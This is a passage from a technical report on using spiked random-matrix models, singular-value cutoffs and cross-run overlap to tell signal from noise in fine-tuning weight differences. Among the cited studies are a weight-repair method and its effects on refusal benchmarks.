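| 1.2 | 2.03 | 0.31 | 56° | 0.09 |
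| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 | 42° | 0.31 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.75 | 30° | 0.56 |
| 4 | 4.25 | 0.94 | 14° | 0.88 |

In the first row, every run contains the same common direction, but the top singular vector of $D$ is no closer to it than a random vector would be. In the second row, the direction's singular value lies above the bulk, but only by 0.03. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that the position of such an outlier varies by order $1/\sqrt n$, which is also about 0.03 for $n = 896$, so a spike this weak would be hard to distinguish from the edge of the bulk.

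These angles are much smaller than the worst-case limits. The noise norm is 2 in these units, so for a single spike Wedin's theorem bounds the sine of the angle by $2/(t-2)$, which is uninformative unless $t$ exceeds 4. At $t = 4$ the actual angle is only 14 degrees.

The threshold is also low in terms of energy. The noise in an 896 by 896 matrix has an energy of 896, and a spike at the threshold has an energy of 1, or about 0.1 percent of the total. In Altaf's two DPO runs, about 8 percent of the energy was common to both. If the noise were independent, that common part could stay below the threshold only if it were spread over more than about 80 equally strong directions. If it were spread equally over 16, each estimated direction would have a squared cosine of 0.8 with the true direction (this report's calculation, for a square matrix).

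The noise does not have to be Gaussian. Feldman (2023), in *Spectral Properties of Elementwise-Transformed Spiked Matrices*, states the same formulas for several spikes at once and for noise with independent entries from any distribution with finite moments. With such noise, the true directions don't have to be random either.

### Rectangular matrices

For a matrix that is not square, let $c$ be the short side divided by the long side, and let the noise unit be $\tau$ times the square root of the long side. The bulk edge is then $1 + \sqrt c$ and the detection threshold is $c^{1/4}$. Above the threshold, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi give

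$$y = \sqrt{\frac{(1+t^2)(c+t^2)}{t^2}}, \qquad \cos^2_{\text{short}} = 1 - \frac{c\,(1+t^2)}{t^2(t^2+c)}, \qquad \cos^2_{\text{long}} = 1 - \frac{c+t^2}{t^2(t^2+1)}.$$

The direction on the side of the matrix with fewer dimensions is always more accurate, as expected from Cai and Zhang's bounds. In a 128 by 896 matrix, a spike with $t = 1$ has a squared cosine of 0.75 on the 128-dimensional output side and 0.43 on the 896-dimensional input side (this report's calculation).

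### How agreement between runs relates to the truth

We cannot measure the angle between an estimate and $S$ directly, but under the spiked model we can calculate it from the angle between estimates from two runs.

Suppose both runs have the same noise level, and write the top output direction of each as a part along the true direction $a$ plus a part perpendicular to it:

$$\hat u_1 = \cos\theta\; a + \sin\theta\; w_1, \qquad \hat u_2 = \cos\theta\; a + \sin\theta\; w_2.$$

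The vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$ come from independent noise. In a space with hundreds of dimensions they are almost perpendicular to each other, so after choosing matching signs for the two estimates,

$$\hat u_1^\top \hat u_2 \approx \cos^2\theta, \qquad (\hat u_1^\top \hat u_2)^2 \approx \cos^4\theta = \left(1 - \frac{1}{t^2}\right)^2.$$

The last equality holds for square matrices, and the rest holds for any shape, on either side. The square root of the squared cosine between the runs therefore estimates the squared cosine between each run and the true common direction. If the squared cosine between two runs is 0.31, each run's squared cosine with the common direction is about 0.56. Two noisy estimates are further from each other than either is from the true direction, so modest agreement between runs understates how accurate each one is.

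In their paper on overlaps, Bun and colleagues derive a more general version for symmetric matrices. The expected squared cosine between an eigenvector of one noisy matrix and an eigenvector of the other is a sum over the true eigenvectors. Each term is the product of the two noisy eigenvectors' squared cosines with one true eigenvector.

For a subspace, the rule works best when applied to each principal angle separately. The unsquared cosine of each principal angle between the runs estimates one squared cosine with the true subspace, so the average of these cosines estimates the overlap with the true subspace. Taking the square root of the overall overlap between runs gives too high an estimate when some directions are much more accurate than others. For example, if one of two directions is perfect and the other is pure noise, the overlap between runs is 0.5 and its square root is 0.71,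 but the overlap with the true subspace is 0.5.

The square root also inflates small values. With $k = 16$ and $m = 896$, the random baseline of 0.018 becomes 0.13, so one would expect a result near 0.13 even with no signal.

The rule can fail completely if the noise is concentrated in one direction. Under recipe B, where the top direction was noise with a random sign, the rule would indicate that $S$ was estimated perfectly even though the true overlap is zero. The product $(\hat u_1^\top\hat u_2)(\hat v_1^\top\hat v_2)$ is a useful safeguard because it stays positive for a common spike, while under recipe B it is $+1$ for half of all pairs of runs and $-1$ for the other half.

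### The cutoff at 4/√3

A direction just outside the bulk is detectable but inaccurate, so keeping it may do more harm than good. In *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, Gavish and Donoho (2013) show which directions to keep to reconstruct $S$ with the smallest squared error.

For one spike in a square matrix, dropping the direction costs the spike's whole energy, $t^2$. Keeping it adds the piece $y\,\hat u\hat v^\top$, which has the wrong strength and a somewhat wrong direction. The error is then

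$$t^2 + y^2 - 2ty\left(1-\frac1{t^2}\right) = 2 + \frac{3}{t^2},$$

after substituting $y = t + 1/t$. Just above the detection threshold, keeping the direction costs about 5 and dropping it costs about 1. The two costs are equal when $t^2 = 3$. A spike of strength $\sqrt3$ appears at

$$y = \sqrt3 + \frac{1}{\sqrt3} = \frac{4}{\sqrt3} \approx 2.309,$$

so one should keep singular values above 2.309 and drop the rest. At this cutoff, the squared cosine with the truth is 2/3, the angle is 35 degrees, and two runs would have a squared cosine of 4/9.

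Gavish and Donoho prove that no other fixed cutoff gives a smaller error in large matrices, whatever the strengths of the spikes. The cutoff also never gives a larger error than setting $k$ to the true rank of $S$, which can keep directions that are too inaccurate to help. The worst-case error from using the true rank is 5/3 times the worst-case error from using the cutoff. The proofs concern very large matrices, but in simulations the cutoff helped noticeably with as few as about 20 rows.

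People who compute a safety subspace usually want to project onto it rather than reconstruct $S$. For them, the cutoff sets a minimum accuracy. In a square matrix, every direction above it has a squared cosine of at least 2/3 with the true direction. A singular value of 2.17 falls below the cutoff, although its direction still has a squared cosine of 0.56. That might be accurate enough for a method that protects directions from later changes, but a claim about what a direction does needs a more accurate estimate.

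### Estimating the noise level from the median

All of this requires the noise unit, which has to be estimated when there is only one checkpoint difference. Gavish and Donoho estimate it from the median singular value, because a few spikes among 896 values barely change the median. For a square noise matrix, the median is 0.808 noise units, so dividing the observed median by 0.808 gives the estimate, and the cutoff is 2.858 times the observed median.

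The other shapes need different constants. The table covers three shapes that occur in Qwen2.5-0.5B, with all singular values in noise units. The values for the two rectangular shapes were calculated for this report from the published formulas and tables.

| Shape | Median of noise | Detection threshold | Bulk edge | Cutoff | Squared cosine at cutoff: output | Squared cosine at cutoff: input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
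| 896 × 896 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.31 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 128 × 896 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 1.38 | 1.64 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 4,864 × 896 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 1.43 | 1.69 | 0.56 | 0.82 |

The full procedure for one matrix is:

1. Compute all the singular values of $D$ and find their median.
2. Divide the median by the constant for the matrix's shape to get the noise unit, then divide every singular value by that unit.
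3. Plot a histogram of the results and check that most of them follow the predicted bulk. If they don't, the noise is not independent with equal variance, and the remaining steps are unreliable.
4. Count the values above the bulk edge, which are the detectable directions, and the values above the cutoff.
5. Convert each value $y$ above the edge into a strength. For a square matrix, $t = \bigl(y + \sqrt{y^2-4}\bigr)/2$. The formulas for the squared cosines then give the accuracy of each direction.

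Suppose an 896 by 896 difference has a median singular value of 0.404. The noise unit is 0.5, the bulk edge is at 1.0 and the cutoff is at 1.155. A singular value of 1.25 is 2.5 units, so $t = 2$ and the squared cosine is 0.75. The true strength of this direction is 1.0, so the measured singular value is 25% too high. A singular value of 1.08 lies between the edge and the cutoff and has a squared cosine of about 0.55, while any value below 1.0 could be noise.

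The median estimates the noise well only if $S$ has few directions. If $S$ has a long tail of weak directions, they raise the median, and the procedure treats part of the signal as noise.

### Parallel analysis

Parallel analysis uses simulation instead of a formula to estimate how large the singular values of unstructured data would be. One version for a checkpoint difference shuffles the entries of $D$ at random, computes the top singular values, and repeats this perhaps a hundred times. It keeps the first direction of $D$ if its singular value exceeds the largest singular value in, say, 95 percent of the shuffled matrices. It then compares the second singular value of $D$ with the second singular values of the shuffled matrices, and so on, stopping at the first direction that fails.

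The simulated matrices have the same size as $D$, so the test accounts for random variation around the bulk edge. It also doesn't require an estimate of the noise level. Donoho, Gavish and Romanov (2020) suggest in *ScreeNOT* that parallel analysis may be better for counting significant directions when reconstruction error doesn't matter. They also cite work by Dobriban and Owen, who replaced the simulation with a calculation.

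One weakness of shuffling here is that the shuffled matrix keeps the signal's energy and spreads it out as extra noise. A single strong direction can therefore raise the simulated edge enough that weaker directions fail the test. For example, the top direction that Altaf found after training SmolLM2-360M on shuffled words held 21 percent of the energy. A direction that strong makes the simulated edge about 12 percent too high (this report's calculation).

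The second weakness is that shuffling evens out noise levels across the matrix. If some rows of $N$ are noisier than others, that unevenness can produce a false signal in the test. Flipping the sign of each entry at random avoids this because every entry keeps its size and position. It also leaves exact zeros from rounding in place. Using sign flips for checkpoint differences is this report's suggestion, and it assumes that positive and negative noise are equally likely.

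Passing the test shows only that $D$ is not a matrix of independent entries. Separating $S$ from strong run-specific directions still requires a second run.

### Do two runs share one underlying matrix?

Bun and colleagues designed a test for this question. It takes two noisy symmetric matrices and calculates how closely their eigenvectors should agree if both contain the same underlying matrix. The calculation needs only the two observed spectra and the type of noise, so the test can be used when the underlying matrix is unknown.

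The squared cosine between two eigenvectors from the bulk is about one divided by the number of dimensions, and any single value is mostly due to chance. The test therefore averages over eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues and, if possible, over repeated samples. In simulations with 500 by 500 matrices, these averages matched the prediction closely, even when the underlying matrix was almost featureless.

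The example with real data uses the correlations between 300 US stocks in two periods, 2004 to 2008 and 2008 to 2013. For each period, Bun and colleagues drew 100 random samples of 600 trading days. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues did not match the prediction, and the strongest one, which describes the movement of the whole market, fitted worst. They suspect that these directions really changed over time, even though they were easy to detect in each period.

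The test can also allow for noise that the two matrices share. If the noise in both has the same variance and a correlation of $\rho$, one multiplies the noise variance in the prediction by $1-\rho$. The corrected prediction matched a simulation with $\rho = 0.54$. A similar correction would be useful for fine-tuning runs that share some training examples, but it would require knowing $\rho$.

Weight matrices are not symmetric, so the published formulas don't apply to them directly. The spiked model gives a simpler check for the directions outside the bulk (this report's adaptation):

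1. For each run, convert the singular value of the direction into a predicted squared cosine with the truth.
2. Multiply the two predictions.
3. Compare the result with the measured squared cosine between the runs.

If both runs have a singular value of 2.5 in a square matrix, the prediction is $0.75 \times 0.75$, or 0.56. A measured value of 0.1 would mean that at least one run has a strong direction that the other lacks, as with the stocks. A measured value of 0.9 would also contradict the model, and would suggest that the runs share noise or that their noise is stronger in certain directions. One comparison is weak evidence, but Qwen2.5-0.5B has 168 matrices, and a consistent deviation across many of them would be hard to explain by chance.

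### Correlated and uneven noise

Unequal noise can push noise directions past the cutoff. Suppose half the columns of a square matrix have ten times the noise variance of the other half. In units of the average noise level, the bulk edge moves from 2 to about 2.32 (this report's calculation). This is above the cutoff of 2.309, so some directions would pass even in a matrix with no signal. Using the median instead of the average lowers the cutoff further, because the median reflects the quieter columns more.

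The function $\varphi$ offers a way out, since the argument that led to $\varphi(y) = 1/t$ never used the shape of the bulk. Whatever the singular values $z_i$ of the noise are, a spike that appears at $y$ in a square matrix has

$$t = \frac{1}{\varphi(y)}, \qquad \cos^2\theta = \frac{\varphi(y)^2}{|\varphi'(y)|},$$

where $\varphi'$ is the slope of $\varphi$. Someone who can estimate the bulk can therefore estimate the strength and accuracy of each outlier.

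ScreeNOT, the method that Donoho and colleagues propose, uses this idea to choose a cutoff. The user supplies the singular values and a generous upper limit $k$ on the number of real directions. The method then proceeds in three steps:

1. Remove the top $k$ singular values, since they may contain signal.
2. Replace them with values extrapolated from the next $k+1$. The extrapolation assumes that the bulk thins out near its edge like a square root, as it does for many types of noise.
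3. Use the completed bulk to calculate $\varphi$, and place the cutoff where keeping a direction starts to reduce the reconstruction error. In a square matrix this is where $y\,\varphi'(y)/\varphi(y) = -2$. For independent noise, the solution is again $4/\sqrt3$.

In one example, a 500 by 500 matrix contains four directions with strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the noise is correlated within each column. With a limit of $k = 12$, ScreeNOT keeps three directions, which is the best number for that matrix. Donoho and colleagues prove that for large matrices, the method almost always finds the cutoff with the smallest error for the given matrix.

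The proof assumes that the noise itself has no outliers, which is a serious restriction for checkpoint differences because $N$ may well contain a few strong run-specific directions. ScreeNOT would count these directions as signal, as would any other method that uses only the singular values of one $D$.

If the noise covariance is known, correcting for it before computing the SVD is better than adjusting the cutoff afterwards. For noise that is correlated between columns, Donoho and colleagues multiply the matrix by the inverse square root of the noise covariance, compute the singular vectors, and then undo the multiplication on the input side. In their setting, the resulting directions are at least as accurate as those from the plain SVD. Two runs would help here too, because $D_1 - D_2$ contains only noise, and its rows and columns show where that noise is largest.

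The gain can determine whether a direction is detectable at all. Mergny, Ko and Krzakala (2024), in *Spectral Phase Transition and Optimal PCA in Block-Structured Spiked models*, study symmetric matrices made of blocks with different noise levels. They divide every entry by its noise variance, adjust the diagonal and take the top eigenvector. This detects the signal at the lowest strength that the best known efficient algorithms can reach. Detection always requires a stronger signal if the entries are left unweighted or divided by the standard deviation instead.

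Extreme values in the noise can also hide the signal. Feldman considers noise from a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces enormous entries. The singular vectors of the raw matrix then contain no information about the signal, however large the matrix is. Setting every entry larger than about 2 to zero makes the signal detectable, but the same step would make detection harder with Gaussian noise.

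Replacing every negative entry with zero discards much of the data, but it raises the detection threshold under Gaussian noise by only about 17 percent. This suggests that the exact zeros from bf16 rounding need not erase a spike. However, Feldman's theorem covers the case where the same function is applied to every entry, while rounding depends on the size of each weight.

### Undetectable by the SVD or by any method

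The detection threshold is a limit on the SVD. Whether another method could detect a weaker signal depends on what is known about the signal. *Phase transitions in spiked matrix estimation* (Miolane, 2019) compares the limit for the top eigenvector with the limit for any method, using symmetric matrices with Gaussian noise. In that setting the top eigenvector becomes informative at $t = 1$, as in the square case above.

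If the entries of the true direction are Gaussian, the top eigenvector is the best possible estimate. Below $t = 1$, no method can recover the direction or even tell whether the matrix contains a signal.

The answer changes if the direction has exploitable structure. In one of Miolane's examples, 5 percent of the entries are large and positive, and the other 95 percent are small and negative. The SVD does not use this pattern, so its threshold is still 1. A method that uses the pattern can in principle do better than guessing from $t \approx 0.77$ upwards (Miolane gives this limit as $t^2 \approx 0.6$). Between 0.77 and 1, the only known way to do so is to weigh all possible signals, which takes far too long for a large matrix. Researchers conjecture that no fast algorithm works in this range, which they call the hard phase. It occurs only when fewer than about 21 percent of the entries are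 large.

Safety training might change only a small share of a layer's neurons, in which case the output directions of the checkpoint difference would have few large entries. A researcher who knew which neurons to look at could restrict the SVD to those rows, which removes most of the noise and keeps most of the signal. Finding no spike in the SVD of the full matrix therefore rules out a strong common direction under the model's assumptions, but not a weaker one concentrated in a few neurons.

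## Checking whether real fine-tuning differences fit the noise model

The spiked model treats a checkpoint difference as a few strong directions plus independent noise. At least one repair method relies on this assumption and works fairly well. But real runs seem to agree with each other much less than the model predicts.

### A repair method built on the model

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, use the noise model to repair fine-tuned models that have lost older abilities. They argue that fine-tuning changes the weights in two ways. Changes that help with the new task build up in a few directions because they reduce the training loss. Each small batch also pushes the weights in a partly random direction, and training doesn't remove the random changes that accumulate. They cite earlier work in which the singular values of trained weight matrices mostly followed the noise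 bulk, and networks still worked after researchers set that bulk to zero.

The DG-Hard method computes the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights, estimates the noise level from the median singular value, and drops every direction whose singular value is below Gavish and Donoho's cutoff. It then adds the remaining directions back to the original weights. This requires no data and takes a few minutes.

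To test it, Abro and Tahir fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks each, then measured each of the 14 checkpoints on nine other benchmarks. Fine-tuning lowered 30 of the 126 scores by at least three points and raised 55. In the worst case, training Qwen on medical exam questions reduced its accuracy on school mathematics from 93.0 to 1.1 percent. DG-Hard restored it to 81.6 percent without reducing medical accuracy.

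| Repair method | Lost performance recovered | Gains on other benchmarks kept | New-task accuracy kept | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DG-Hard | 80.9% | 73.1% | 97.3% | 83.3 |
| Halve the whole update | 76.3% | 55.8% | 97.5% | 76.4 |
| Undo 90% of the individual weight changes | 86.9% | −6.2% | 77.8% | 0.0 |

The combined score also counts damage to benchmarks that fine-tuning had left unchanged, and a very low value on any one measure pulls it towards zero. DG-Hard has the best score overall, but its lead comes from Qwen, where it beat halving on six tasks and tied on the seventh. On Llama, halving did better on four tasks, DG-Hard did better on one, and they tied on two. Each checkpoint comes from a single training run, so these results can't show whether the directions DG-Hard keeps would reappear in another run.

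### How closely the spectrum fits

Abro and Tahir check the model's fit on the fine-tuning difference for one feed-forward matrix, from layer 14 of Llama, with 8,192 rows and 3,072 columns. Thirty of the difference's singular values lie above the cutoff and the other 3,042 at or below the bulk edge. The fit score is 100 minus the largest vertical distance, in percentage points, between the cumulative distribution of the singular values and the one that pure noise would produce. The full difference scores 93.1, the 30 kept directions score 1.0 and the discarded part scores 94.0.

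A score of 94 is low for a real noise matrix of this size, which should score above 99 (this report's estimate). The singular values of a large random matrix lie very close to their predicted positions, so chance can't explain a score six points below perfect. Removing the 30 strong directions, about 1 percent of the total, improved the score by only 0.9 points, and the remaining mismatch is in the part that the model treats as noise.

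This type of matrix is also one of the most favourable for the model. Abro and Tahir report how much of each difference's energy lies below the bulk edge, averaged over several checkpoints:

| Matrix type | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, gate | 93% | 94% |
| Feed-forward, up | 92% | 93% |
| Feed-forward, down | 51% | 59% |
| Attention, query | 2.5% | 91% |
| Attention, key | 36% | 39% |
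| Attention, value | 44% | 35% |
| Attention, output | 2.7% | 19% |

In Llama's query matrices, 97.5 percent of the energy lies above the edge. Either almost the whole update is signal, or the median is a poor guide to the noise. A long tail of weak directions would produce this high share by lowering the median and therefore the edge. Abro and Tahir suggest that Qwen's reasoning training may explain the difference between the two models, but they haven't tested this. The table's averages are also hard to reconcile with another of their results. When they applied the cut only to the attention and embedding matrices of the Llama model trained on medical questions, it removed about 24 percent of the update's energy (this report's calculation), several times what the averages suggest.

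Altaf's measurements also test the shape of the bulk. The signed cosine between two supervised fine-tuning runs of Qwen2.5-0.5B was 0.189, so about 81 percent of the energy would be run-specific. If that part were independent noise and the rest lay in a few strong directions, capturing 90 percent of the energy would take about 68 percent of the directions. Altaf measured 54 percent, so the measured spectrum falls off more steeply than the model predicts, even after allowing for the strong directions. This is this report's own calculation, and it treats averages over matrices as if they described one matrix.

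Other researchers use the same decomposition more cautiously. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) treats it as a modelling device for deciding how much of an image model to prune, and does not claim that trained weights consist of independent noise and a low-rank signal. In *From SGD to Spectra* (2025), the singular values of a network's weights initially match the predicted bulk, but after 400 batches a shoulder of large singular values lies outside it. The paper hypothesizes that training noise is stronger along the directions that already dominate the matrix.

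### Whether the removed part was noise

The repair could work because it removes noise, even if the spectrum fits imperfectly. But it also makes the update much smaller, which by itself restores some of the original model's abilities. DG-Hard removed about 90 and 97 percent of the update's energy for the two checkpoints where Abro and Tahir report sizes (this report's calculation).

They address this by comparing methods at roughly the same update size. With the update at half its original norm, DG-Hard scored 81.5 and uniform scaling scored 67.5 on Qwen trained on a pronoun-resolution task. On Llama trained on medical questions, the scores were 90.4 and 72.8, although DG-Hard's update was a little smaller there (0.43 of the original norm). So it matters which directions one keeps, at least on these two checkpoints.

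However, the same comparison also casts some doubt on the noise model. To reach the larger size, DG-Hard had to keep directions below the theoretical cutoff, and its scores rose from 72.6 to 81.5 and from 79.5 to 90.4, so some of the directions that the standard method discards seem useful. Gavish and Donoho's cutoff minimises the error in reconstructing a matrix, which need not give the best-performing model. *Does Muon Need Fine-Grained Spectral Shaping?* (2026) estimates a noise edge for the updates of the Muon optimizer from the difference between two halves of each batch. It similarly notes that this edge is not an exact boundary between signal and noise and does not justify discarding everything below it.

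Altaf added independent Gaussian noise of the same size as the real post-training update to the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, and its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 59.5 percent to between 4 and 5 percent. A random update with exactly the real update's singular values lowered it to 5.8 percent, whereas the real update raised it to 64.5 percent. If most of the real update were noise of this kind, the instruction-tuned model should have been badly damaged too. The singular values are also a poor guide to a model's behaviour, since two updates with the same values had opposite effects.

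In a smaller test on 300 problems, Altaf removed the weaker directions of the real update, which held 59 percent of its energy. Accuracy fell by 4.2 points (95 percent interval 1.4 to 6.9), so those directions apparently did something useful. This doesn't directly contradict Abro and Tahir's results, because a model learns far more in post-training than in fine-tuning on one narrow task, and more of what it learns may be in the weaker directions.

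### What happened to refusals

Abro and Tahir also report safety results for six of the 14 checkpoints. HarmBench measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, XSTest measures how often it refuses harmless ones, and StrongREJECT rates how harmful its answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. Each entry below gives the values before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning and after repair.

| Model and task | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Harmfulness of answers |
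|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, pronouns | 96.0 → 81.0 → 94.5 | 2.8 → 0.8 → 1.2 | 0.016 → 0.016 → 0.010 |
| Qwen, answer ranking | 97.0 → 100.0 → 97.0 | 2.8 → 15.6 → 4.0 | 0.016 → 0.008 → 0.008 |
| Qwen, medicine | 95.0 → 99.5 → 91.5 | 2.0 → 4.4 → 1.2 | 0.008 → 0.010 → 0.013 |
| Llama, pronouns | 88.0 → 75.5 → 84.0 | 8.0 → 3.6 → 5.6 | 0.048 → 0.140 → 0.093 |
| Llama, answer ranking | 87.5 → 84.5 → 87.5 | 7.6 → 4.4 → 6.8 | 0.053 → 0.057 → 0.046 |
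| Llama, medicine | 87.5 → 79.0 → 84.0 | 7.6 → 4.0 → 5.2 | 0.054 → 0.080 → 0.066 |

In all four cases where fine-tuning had reduced refusals of harmful requests, the repair recovered more than half of the loss. The other results are mixed. After the medical training, the repaired Qwen model refused fewer harmful requests than either the original or the fine-tuned model, and its answers were slightly more harmful. On Llama, fine-tuning had reduced unnecessary refusals, and the repair brought some of them back.

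Most of these changes look like a partial return to the original model. In 13 of the 18 comparisons, the repaired value lies between the original and fine-tuned values or equals one of them (this report's count, from the unrounded results). Halving the update might have had a similar effect, but the safety table doesn't include that comparison. Small differences are also unreliable. The three Qwen rows start from the same model, but its measured refusal rate ranges from 95 to 97 percent and its harmfulness score differs by a factor of two.

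These results provide little evidence about a safety subspace in $D$. Both models were already aligned before this fine-tuning, so the refusals come from the original weights. DG-Hard could restore the refusals by removing changes that interfered with them, even if none of the directions it kept were related to safety.

### Passing the test without being related

Altaf counted the directions in a released update that are stronger than the strongest direction of a Gaussian matrix with the same shape and total energy. The average per matrix was 22 for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-0.5B and 243 for Qwen3-8B, or about 3 and 8 percent of all directions (this report's calculation). All 13 pairs in the study averaged at least 22. The coding version of Qwen2.5-0.5B averaged 44. The reinforcement learning stage of OLMo 2 averaged 99, even though rounding left half of its weights unchanged.

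Even the difference between two unrelated models would pass this test, as the spectrum of the mismatched OLMo checkpoints suggested. The strong directions of two separately trained matrices are nearly perpendicular, so subtracting one matrix from the other leaves both sets nearly unchanged. The query matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B have an average stable rank of 0.058 times the maximum. If we subtract two unrelated matrices like this with equal norms, the energy doubles but the top singular value stays about the same, so the stable rank rises to about 0.116 times the maximum, compared with 0.25 for a Gaussian matrix. The top direction would therefore be about 1.5 times as strong as the Gaussian edge, even though the difference does not come from fine-tuning (this report's calculation).

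### What the model predicts for a second run

The noise model's prediction about a second run is harder to satisfy. This report's own calculation, below, combines Altaf's averages for supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-0.5B and applies them to one 896 by 896 query matrix with $\lVert D\rVert_F = 1$.

1. The query matrices have an average stable rank of 0.032 times the maximum, or 28.7. The top singular value is therefore $1/\sqrt{28.7} = 0.187$.
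2. The signed cosine of 0.189 implies that run-specific variation holds 81 percent of the energy. If this is independent noise, one noise unit is $\sqrt{0.811/896} = 0.030$ and the bulk edge is at 0.060.
3. The top singular value is then 6.2 noise units, about three times the edge. This corresponds to a spike of strength $t = 6.0$, whose estimated direction has a squared cosine of 0.97 with the true one.
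4. Two runs should therefore have top directions with a squared cosine of $0.97^2$, or about 0.95.

Altaf measured an overlap of 0.32 between the top-16 output subspaces. For any square matrix, the top singular value in noise units is $1/\sqrt{s(1-c)}$, where $s$ is the stable rank as a fraction of the maximum and $c$ is the signed cosine, so the matrix size cancels out of the calculation. For SmolLM2-360M, the same calculation predicts 0.98 for the top direction, and the measured top-16 overlap is 0.51.

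These numbers are not directly comparable. The stable rank is for query matrices only, but the cosine and the overlap are averages over all seven matrix types. The second run also used a new data sample, with 19 percent of the training examples in common, so the seed is not the only source of variation. Finally, the prediction is for one direction, but the measured overlap is an average over sixteen. Even if the top direction reached 0.95, the overall overlap would be 0.32 if the other fifteen averaged 0.28.

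The measured overlap therefore doesn't refute the prediction for the top direction, but it is hard to explain if the signal has only a few strong directions. After subtracting the top direction, about 16 percent of the total energy would still belong to the common update. If that energy were spread evenly over the next fifteen directions, the model would predict a top-16 overlap of about 0.84. Two features of real updates could explain why the measured overlap is so much lower.

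### Concentrated variation

The run-specific variation may have strong directions of its own. Suppose five of the top sixteen directions come from the common update and reappear perfectly, while the other eleven are specific to each run. The overlap would then be about 5/16, or 0.31, even if all sixteen lay well above the Gaussian edge.

There are theoretical reasons to expect this. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (Park, Bocchi and colleagues, 2026) notes that noise from small-batch training generally has correlations that change both the bulk and the spikes. It also sketches how large fluctuations could build up along soft directions, in which the weights can move with little effect on the loss. In its approximation, the variance along a direction is inversely proportional to the square of the loss's curvature there, so a direction with a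 tenth of the curvature would have a hundred times the variance. The paper presents this part as schematic, and it describes a model near the end of training rather than a short fine-tuning run.

Simulations by Park and colleagues also show that a strong direction may not contain a lasting signal. When the learning rate is too high, isolated eigenvalues can appear early in training, but their eigenvectors become less aligned with the signal as training continues. When the true signal is unknown, Park and colleagues suggest comparing the top eigenvectors from different random seeds.

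### A cut without a gap

The other possibility is that the runs share many directions of similar strength, so the cut at sixteen separates them almost arbitrarily. The top-16 subspace would then be unstable even if every direction were real and detectable.

*Spectral Edge Dynamics* describes an extreme case of this. It stacks about ten successive updates to a whole model into one matrix and computes its singular values. Even the smallest is between 9 and 300 times the detection threshold, so a noise test would keep every direction. Yet on a scale from 0 to 1, stability is 0.82 for the strongest direction, 0.23 for the second, and close to zero for the weakest. The paper attributes this variation to the gaps between neighbouring singular values. At the gap it uses for GPT-2, one singular value is on average only 8 percent larger than the next.

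The same may not be true of a final checkpoint difference. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* studies a matrix with about ten rows and up to a hundred million columns, and notes that the noise threshold could become relevant for single layers with about a thousand dimensions. Weight matrices are closer to that case, so noise and small gaps may both matter.

The lack of a gap in signal strength after the sixteenth direction could still explain the whole discrepancy in the query matrix. Suppose the common update has one strong direction and 34 weaker ones that share the remaining energy equally. Each weaker direction would have a strength of about 2.3 noise units, well above the detection threshold. But the top 16 directions from each run would include a different 15-dimensional part of that 34-dimensional space, so the model would predict a top-16 overlap of about 0.33. In this example, the measured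 overlap is consistent with independent noise, as long as the signal has many more than sixteen directions.

### Telling the two explanations apart

Someone with the weights of two runs could distinguish these explanations by computing the overlap for many values of $k$. In the example with 34 equal directions, the overlap would be 0.95 at $k=1$, fall to 0.23 at $k=7$, then rise to 0.33 at $k=16$ and 0.65 at $k=35$. A rise like this would suggest that the cuts at smaller $k$ had split a group of directions shared by both runs. Strong run-specific directions would give no reason to expect a second peak.

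A simpler version keeps the top sixteen directions of the first run and measures how much of them lies in a larger subspace of the second run. With 34 equal common directions, the top 35 directions of the second run would contain about 66 percent of the first run's top sixteen, because the missing directions are only slightly further down the list. With five common and eleven run-specific directions, the share would stay near 33 percent. (All of these values are this report's calculations for idealised examples.)

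The difference between the runs, $D_1 - D_2$, is a more direct check than overlap, which ignores signs and inputs. For the query matrix above, the largest singular value of this difference would be about 0.085 under independent noise, and about 0.17 or more if the variation were as concentrated as the update itself. Both explanations could hold at once, since a long tail without clear gaps can coexist with a few strong run-specific directions.

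### A second run as the reference

A singular value above the Gaussian edge is evidence against independent noise, but it doesn't show that the direction would reappear in another run or that it is related to safety.

*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) uses a more demanding reference. It tests whether the difference between a base model and a fine-tuned model exceeds what a second run of the same recipe produces. The paper studies activations, but the same idea works for weights if we replace the Gaussian edge with the noise norm estimated from $D_1 - D_2$. If the run-specific variation in the query matrix is as concentrated as the update, its top singular value is about 0.168, compared with 0.187 for the update, so the strongest direction in $D$ barely exceeds the noise.

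## Repeating the training with new seeds, data and objectives

Altaf fine-tuned all the weights of two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, then repeated most of the runs with a new random seed and a new data sample from the same source. Each instruction run trained for three epochs on 10,000 examples. The table below shows the overlap between the top 16 output directions of each matrix's update in the two runs, averaged over all attention and feed-forward matrices. The last column shows the share of the first Qwen run's training examples that the second run also used.

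| Pair of runs | Overlap, Qwen | Overlap, SmolLM2 | Signed cosine, Qwen | Signed cosine, SmolLM2 | Shared examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, two seeds | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.189 | 0.420 | 19% |
| Wikipedia, two seeds | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.080 | 0.329 | 1% |
| Python code, two seeds | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.083 | 0.337 | 6% |
| Python code, short and long run | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.448 | 0.676 | 97% |
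| Instructions and Wikipedia | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.006 | 0.004 | – |
| Instructions and code | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.003 | 0.004 | – |
| Wikipedia and code | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.004 | 0.003 | – |
| Wikipedia and the same articles shuffled | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.068 | 0.100 | 100% |
| Real preferences, two seeds | 0.28 | – | 0.084 | – | 16% |
| Real and half-swapped preferences | 0.27 | – | 0.040 | – | 100% |
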